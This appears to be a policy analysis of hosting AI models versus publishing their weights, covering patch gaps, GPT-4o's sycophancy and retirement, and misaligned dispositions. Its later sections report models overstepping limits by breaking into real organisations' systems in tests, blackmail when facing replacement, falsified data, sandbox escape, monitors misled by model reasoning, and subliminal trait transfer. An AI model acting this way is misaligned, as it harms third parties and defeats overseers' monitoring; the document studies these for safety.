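Repairing a flaw can also point attackers to it. In an open-source project, the changed code is often public before the update reaches users, and comparing the old code with the new can reveal what was wrong. Security people call this interval the patch gap. Until recently, attackers needed considerable skill and time to exploit the gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains how GLM-5.3 built its $1,000 Firefox exploits. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours for each of the six versions, released between 17 September and 26 October, and only information that was public at the time. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Anyone who opened the resulting webpage in the affected version would have sent the attacker a file from their computer without clicking on anything.

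The $1,000 figure understates how hard the attack was to set up. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox tests, including building a realistic environment. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also had to combine the published fix with a separate, undisclosed flaw. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. A similar effort against Google Chrome cost about the same in total and failed, though a stronger model or better prompts might succeed.

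None of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for the tests, including Z.ai, refused a request. The team had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as an attacker would. The companies could have stopped the requests, but in these tests their hosting gave no more protection than a downloaded copy would have.

More frequent updates would shrink the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now release one every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and ships in the next update, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit. The attacker would have a working exploit for about 1.8 days on average before the update ships, compared with about 12 days if updates came every four weeks. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which is difficult for projects that do all their work in the open.

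How much Glasswing's patches improved safety depends partly on when they were released. Publishing a fix was relatively safe while only Anthropic's partners had a model this good. Once GLM-5.3 was available, each new fix also gave attackers an easy lead to the flaw it repaired. Defenders therefore benefit most if they release their fixes before an equivalent model becomes available, which very few open-source maintainers managed to do.

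### Defenders who could not get in

Custody directly harms defenders when a host's safeguards mistake them for attackers. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected them. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried it out during an evaluation.

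Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the log to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave the company, and it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

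GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only about a month. Without them, or another capable open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had to do the analysis more slowly or find a host willing to help. Releasing an open-weight model this capable ends the recall window for some attacks, but the defenders in this case also needed one.

Fortune (2026) reported that this choice attracted even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face promotes open models, so it had an obvious reason to publicise the story. But it added that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to test a capable self-hosted model before they need one.

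Hosts can reduce the problem without dropping their safeguards. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the host lacked a way to verify where the log came from and who was asking. OpenMined, a nonprofit, is developing technology for this kind of check. A simpler remedy is to approve defenders in advance, and Anthropic had already started a programme that lets verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards.

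Advance approval mainly helps organisations that expect to need it. A small hospital that comes under attack probably won't have applied. It also can't easily run a model the size of GLM-5.2, so fast emergency approval would help it more than publishing the weights. Even registered defenders can lose access if a model is withdrawn for everyone, as Fable 5 was in June.

### Where a few months are enough

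In 2026, AISI measured a head start of four to seven months for hacking. About five months seems long enough for software whose owner can both repair it and update users automatically. Mozilla found hundreds of flaws and shipped the repairs within weeks. Cloud companies are in a similar position because they run the software themselves. They won't find every flaw in that time, but they can make the easiest attacks much harder.

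Five months can be enough to fix the worst flaws in volunteer-maintained open-source software if someone helps check and repair them, but Glasswing's record suggests that it isn't enough to fix everything a model can find. Organisations that use the software also have to install the fixes. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

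Five months hardly helps with equipment that people seldom update. A security vendor in SecureWorld's *Alert* cites old networked cameras, door controls and heating systems, whose owners may not know they have them. The vendor sells protection for such devices, but the point is sound. Isolating these devices from the internet or replacing them is more realistic than waiting for a patch.

The head start is over for much fraud and propaganda. Older models and several open-weight ones write persuasive messages well enough that withdrawing the newest model would prevent little of this misuse. A host can still ban the scammers it catches, but banks and online platforms have to provide most of the remaining protection, for instance by checking unusual payments. Mythos Preview helped one Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email.

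A few months falls furthest short of what defenders need against biological attacks, because much of the work takes years. Software companies can copy a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through development, safety trials and manufacture before health workers can give it to people one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, yet approval still came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires cooperation from suppliers in many countries, and probably new laws. Stockpiling protective equipment takes money and factory time.

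Attackers are slower in biology too. They need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so good advice from a model doesn't get them a weapon in two days for $1,000. That may give defenders extra time after an equivalent model arrives, though no one can say how much. Hosts also have reason to keep blocking requests for such advice, because an interrupted project may be hard to restart. WDBO reports that Anthropic stopped research that could have led to biological weapons and strengthened the biology safeguards in its latest models.

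SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. Hosting can therefore provide only a small part of the time needed to prepare biological defences. The rest has to come from warnings before release that governments can act on at once, like the one OpenAI gave with Deep Research.

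## Custody against slow-onset harms

Some harms take longer to notice than rivals take to catch up. If people come to depend on a chatbot over a year and open-weight models match it in five months, the recall window described earlier closes before anyone knows something is wrong. People may lose a skill just as slowly, and could lose influence over their institutions across decades.

Recall can still help after that if the harm is specific to one model. Emotional dependence is partly specific to a model, because people can become attached to the way one model talks. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI reversed one of the model's faults within a week, but needed two attempts, six months apart, to retire it from ChatGPT.

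### A fault anyone could see

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly because the people who tried the update liked it. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company had no specific test for flattery before release. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small trial with users went well.

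The public noticed the fault immediately because a single answer was enough to reveal it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Because the fault was so easy to see, OpenAI could within days start the rollback described earlier.

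The version OpenAI restored flattered people too. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and programming. This problem is likely to be worse with slow-onset harms, because by the time anyone notices one, the fault behind it may be in every version the host would want to restore.

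Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises were, or how often ChatGPT caused them. But the reporters describe ChatGPT encouraging some people's delusions throughout the spring and summer, well after the rollback.

### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

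| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released the flattering update |
| 28 April 2025 | Began restoring the March version |
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users |
| 12 August 2025 | Announced GPT-4o's return for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

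The August removal was a product upgrade, not a safety recall, although OpenAI said GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Users got no warning, and many were distraught. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by Sunday 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and that he called the sudden removal of models people depended on for work "a mistake". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the fuller announcement to the following Tuesday. According to VentureBeat, Altman also pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

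Two studies examined why people objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in many languages up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

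Both samples include only people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how many users depended on GPT-4o. Wu also used a language model to classify the posts and has so far published reliability checks for only part of the classification. The studies suggest that these users wouldn't have accepted another model as a substitute just because it scored as well on a benchmark. Recalling GPT-4o could therefore still change what they were exposed to long after rival models had matched its abilities, but by then the recall also hurt the people it might have protected.

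OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this as about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions of daily users, which would raise the estimate to at least 200,000. Petitioners objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, so 0.1% probably understates how many would have liked to keep it.

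OpenAI made GPT-4o easier to retire by waiting six months and offering replacements closer to what people wanted. A host that has discovered a serious harm may not want to wait that long. After GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT, developers could still use it through the API, and some users built their own versions that way. That access is expected to end in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

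*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a coalition of campaigners asked OpenAI in July to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. None of those categories covers emotional reliance, and the version the coalition wants appears to be the one that Altman had called too sycophantic. Old models seem safest to publish when the worry is hacking, because newer public models can already do more, but publishing this one would make a known fault permanently available.

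### How many people showed signs of harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the best figures on how many ChatGPT users may be at risk. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at about that time. The last column shows how many fewer undesirable answers clinicians found from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in conversations that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult.

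| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement could greatly change the results. Clinicians agreed with one another about answers only 71–77% of the time.

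When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.05% of users are dangerously attached, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of users, close to OpenAI's published figure, but more than two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because people may depend heavily on a chatbot without mentioning it.

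The estimates also came after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. Without a comparable figure from before August 2025, they can't show whether GPT-4o made people more dependent or whether the newer model helped.

### Late knowledge, costly change

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later they understand the effects, but changing the technology has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasises that by then some groups have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

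GPT-4o fits this pattern fairly well. In May 2024 OpenAI could have given it a cooler personality without upsetting anyone, but had little evidence that it should. By August 2025 it had more evidence, but customers were saying they had lost a friend. Even if no other company had a chatbot, withdrawing GPT-4o would have become harder as more people built their routines around it. In the economic models of irreversible adoption discussed earlier, users have a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, whereas here that chance grows with time.

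Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that emotional attachment shortens the time companies and regulators have to intervene. The study covers only 150 posts from about 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal, so it can show that people were upset but not how quickly the chance to intervene disappears. OpenAI's second attempt at removal suggests that this chance can return if the host gives people time and a replacement they can accept.

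Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct. Hosted models are technically easy to correct, since a host can change one for everybody overnight, but correcting them becomes much harder once people have organised their lives or work around them. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reconsiders his work in light of concerns about accountability and public engagement. Those concerns apply here too, because a host can keep its model easy to change while giving users no say in the changes.

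Loss of skill can make withdrawing an AI system directly dangerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. The AI was also a specialised image system, not a chatbot.

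If the AI did cause the decline, switching it off would leave patients with doctors who were worse at the task than before they started using it, at least until they had practised again. A hospital could reduce this danger by having its doctors do some examinations without AI from the start. This works equally well whether the AI runs on the hospital's own computers or a company's.

### Harms that come from many systems

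People were attached to chatbots before GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that in 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an earlier OpenAI model. Some of its users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, which alarmed some OpenAI staff. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Replika kept operating, and in 2023 its users were grieving again when it removed erotic role-play. Users' dependence on Replika had continued after OpenAI withdrew the underlying model.

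Recall is weakest against harms that come from the combined effect of many AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most developed argument about such harms. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

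Competition speeds up this process, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in others. If most wealth comes from AI, for instance, its owners can use that wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to redistribute it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

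People could use AI to protect themselves. An assistant that faithfully served its user could warn of the drift, help people organise against it and explain what a new law would do. This would help, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure. A worker with an excellent AI adviser would still have little bargaining power against an employer who no longer needs workers.

Others would point out that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners, for example, vote and own property, and governments take care not to offend them. If voters can tax the profits of AI, they may not need jobs to share in them. This points to a real weakness in the argument, but pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on working people. Nobody knows how well elections and property rights would hold up if that dependence ended. The thesis is a forecast, and no one has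 measured how far the process has gone.

If the forecast is even partly right, withdrawing a single model would do almost nothing, because a company that had replaced its accounts department with one host's AI would rent another's. Withdrawing every hosted model at once would have a large effect, but it would stop payrolls and hospital systems, and a government that used the same models to collect taxes would be reluctant to order it. Rules about which decisions must stay with people, or how many trained staff an essential service must keep, look more promising, and they would apply to both open-weight and hosted models.

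### What a host can see and adjust

Custody still helps hosts address slow-onset harms because they can observe how people use a model and change it gradually without withdrawing it.

A host can collect a large amount of information about how people use its models. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025 and found that 28.3% of use was for guidance. A host can also compare groups of users, for instance by moving some to a new model six months before the others.

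Detecting a rare harm requires comparison groups so large that only a host is likely to have them. Suppose a new model raises the share of users with heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.165%. By a standard calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the change would need about 1.1 million people in each group, or roughly one in 700 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people for a month-long study in 2024, and at these rates only one or two of them would have shown signs of heightened attachment. However large the groups are, a study can't detect a harm before it develops, so it would have to run for six months to find one that takes six months to appear.

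OpenAI has already changed ChatGPT's behaviour in this way. Wu notes that in September 2025 the company confirmed it could move emotional conversations to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimated that the update cut answers falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance.

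Outside tests support some of this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to spot harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but still poor at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The improvements were clearest in emergencies and weakest for harms that build up slowly. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but so far just for self-harm and harm to others.

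Adjustments can also introduce new faults. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score the answers out of ten. Empathy scores barely differed. The crisis detection score rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The researchers used their own scoring product, and the ten-turn conversations were far too short to show dependence. Still, the results give hosts a reason to test for more than the harm they are trying to fix.

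Small changes don't necessarily upset users less than withdrawing a model does, either. Of the #Keep4o posts that made a demand, 21% objected to switching between models or to other changes in behaviour. A host can avoid some of this anger by announcing what it changes and why.

### Will hosts look, and publish what they find?

These advantages are worth little if the host doesn't look for the harm. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The company had some warning by March, when it published research with MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People with problems may use ChatGPT more, so this didn't prove that ChatGPT was harming them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers suggested encouraging people to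 take breaks during very long sessions, but that the idea made no progress for months.

Commercial incentives help explain why. In the trial before the flattering update, users of the new version were more likely to come back every day, which the company counted as success even though dependent users also come back every day. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI was also searching for signs of suicide and self-harm, so it was pursuing user growth and safety at the same time. One drawback of these searches is that they require the company to examine very private conversations.

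By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which gave it a strong reason to prevent more. But a company that measures a harm also creates evidence that it knew about the harm, and its lawyers may prefer not to publish the results. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its October estimates anyway, although it did so in an announcement about how much its model had improved.

The most useful missing figure is how many users showed heightened attachment while GPT-4o was the default. OpenAI may be able to supply it, because its usage study drew on conversations from that period. The company could apply the October method to a sample of those conversations and let an outside evaluator check the result. Regulators could ask every large host for the same measurements at fixed intervals, so that no company could publish only when the results were good.

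## Custody against misaligned dispositions

A disposition is misaligned when it leads a model to act in ways its developer did not intend, such as breaking into a stranger's computers to finish an ordinary task. Few people would seek out such a fault in another model, as with GPT-4o's flattery, so withdrawing the model can remove the harm even after rivals have caught up. Withdrawal matters more here than against misuse, since Toner doubts that adaptation would help much against systems that escape human control.

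A recall works only if the host notices the fault and is willing to withdraw a model that earns it money. The fault must also not have spread to other models by then.

### Four break-ins during testing

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, built by an outside firm, that required it to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen released versions.

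Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that a company with the same name as the fictional target must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

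Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

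Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

To compare its models, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. These figures show how much a recall might achieve. A recall moves users from one model to another, so it removes only the difference between them. If the withdrawn model misbehaves at rate r and its replacement at rate s, then:

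share of harm removed = (r − s) ÷ r

The lag doesn't appear in this formula. The last column of the table applies it to a switch away from Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Harm removed by switching from Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 52% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 73% |
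| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 74% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 85% |

The rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The best replacement model also depends on the fault. In another set of tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. Switching from Mythos 5 to Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have made escape attempts slightly more common while reducing the other fault.

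### How long the faults went unnoticed

The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. In July the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs, but the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missed runs while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

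Anthropic took longer still to recognise a disposition behind the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. About six weeks later, after replaying the episodes and examining the models' internal activity, the company concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, a less dangerous mistake that took about two months to come out. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged the effects of this and similar actions on real websites to be minimal. It still suspended live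 internet access for all its internal evaluations, which a host can do without withdrawing any model.

Such delays let the harm from a disposition accumulate, but a recall can help even seven months late if people are still using the model and its replacement is better.

Hosts can use monitors to detect misbehaviour sooner, though a model's reasoning can mislead them. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that can stop a run as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Customers of the released models therefore had protection that the test runs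 lacked.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed faults this serious. Such checks are also getting harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports tests of many developers' models for deception and sabotage. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in only 0.17%. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

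### Whether the host will act

Anthropic passed up a chance to make Mythos 5 less reckless before release. It trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included some tasks that had no legitimate solution, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Training for the second left out those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the variation Anthropic had seen before.

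The company now calls dropping those tasks a mistake and says it won't accept such a compromise with more powerful models. The evidence at the time was weak, and the company suspected that the tasks made the model lazy. Still, the episode resembles OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. Users like models that agree with them, and models that keep going without asking questions. The host has a commercial reason to overlook a bad disposition when it is part of a model's appeal.

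OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped its planned October release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

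This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales because of a model's disposition. It is much weaker evidence for custody, because OpenAI made the decision before release and had no customers to cut off. A developer of open-weight models could have done the same by keeping the weights to itself. After the break-ins, Anthropic's stated remedies were better monitors, more secure test environments and changes to training, rather than a recall.

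### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A recall may also come too late if the faulty model has already helped to train others. Developers routinely train new models on older models' outputs, and can filter out outputs that show the fault. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that filtering may not be enough, because a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

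In the basic experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers. Then they train a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, without mentioning wolves, and ask it for its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues ran this experiment on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under the model's default instructions.

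*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher model that it loves an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires much the same shift, along with the preference. The same concept corresponds to a different direction in a different model, so the numbers pass on little or none of the preference. When Blank and colleagues applied directions taken from an OLMo model to that same model, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model.

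The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. It also vanished when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, which takes less compute and is the method most of these experiments use. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did transfer a preference when they retrained all the weights of a small model. They also found some transfer between unrelated models. Their table counts runs in which the student's preference ended up stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

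| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base, as researchers first thought it did, but it is rare and weak without one. The models tested were very small and the trait was a preference for particular animals, so the figures can't show how readily recklessness would pass between models like Mythos 5 and its successors.

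If a misaligned disposition does pass this way, a host's own later models are more exposed than a rival's copies. The host may build a new model on the same base as the old one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It can also train on the old model's probabilities for every possible next word, which outsiders can't get through an API. Tang and colleagues found that training on those probabilities with a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A company distilling Claude from outside usually has a different base and only Claude's text.

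Outside copies can still learn a fault from answers that display it. If Claude's answers show it arguing its way around a restriction, a student model trained on them will learn to do the same, though the outside developer can look for such answers and remove them. Before recalling a model for a bad disposition, a host should check which of its newer models were trained on the faulty model's outputs, since only the host is likely to have those records.

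### The same fault from similar training

A fault can also appear in many developers' models without passing between them. Most leading developers use reinforcement learning on similar tasks, such as programming problems with automatic checks. If a fault helps a model pass those checks, each developer may separately train it into their own models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

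The Price equation from evolutionary biology expresses a similar idea. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include a dishonest shortcut, and those answers earn 0.6 points on average while the others earn 0.5. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the shortcut's share rises to about 23% after one round and 61% after ten. These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation closely tracked such changes in experiments on small models. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, provided that some answers showed them at the start.

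Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the grader will reward instead of what the developer wanted. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. But the LessWrong blogger vigji tried to repeat the result on the open model Olmo 3 while taking a training course and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the effect may depend on details that differ between developers.

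Other evidence also suggests that different developers' models share faults. The Jerusalem Post recounts tests from 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of some simulated scenarios when it faced replacement. Other developers' models behaved similarly. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. When Anthropic simulated that attack, none of its released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

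Recalling a model is much less useful when rival models share its faults. If users switch from a model that misbehaves 36% of the time to one that misbehaves 30% of the time, only a sixth of the harm is removed. Fixing the training tasks that reward the misbehavior would help more. Custody lets one developer do that for all its own users, but other developers have to fix their training too.

### A system that hides its aims

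A recall requires people to see the fault and to be able to withdraw the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that both conditions would fail together with a sufficiently capable system. Developers can train a system to behave well without controlling what it is trying to achieve. A system that understood its situation would expect its developer to retrain or withdraw it if it showed the wrong aims. Whatever its aims, it would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it.

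Humanity would then get only one critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could apply the lessons of this one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Experience with weaker systems would be of limited help, because none of them could have overpowered humanity.

On this view, custody protects against flattery and clumsy break-ins but not against the danger that could kill everyone. If a system copied itself to machines outside its developer's control, the developer could no more recall it than a model whose weights are public.

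Current models can often tell when they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to Apollo Research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when asked whether it was in a test. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm after Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Apollo also found that GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour.

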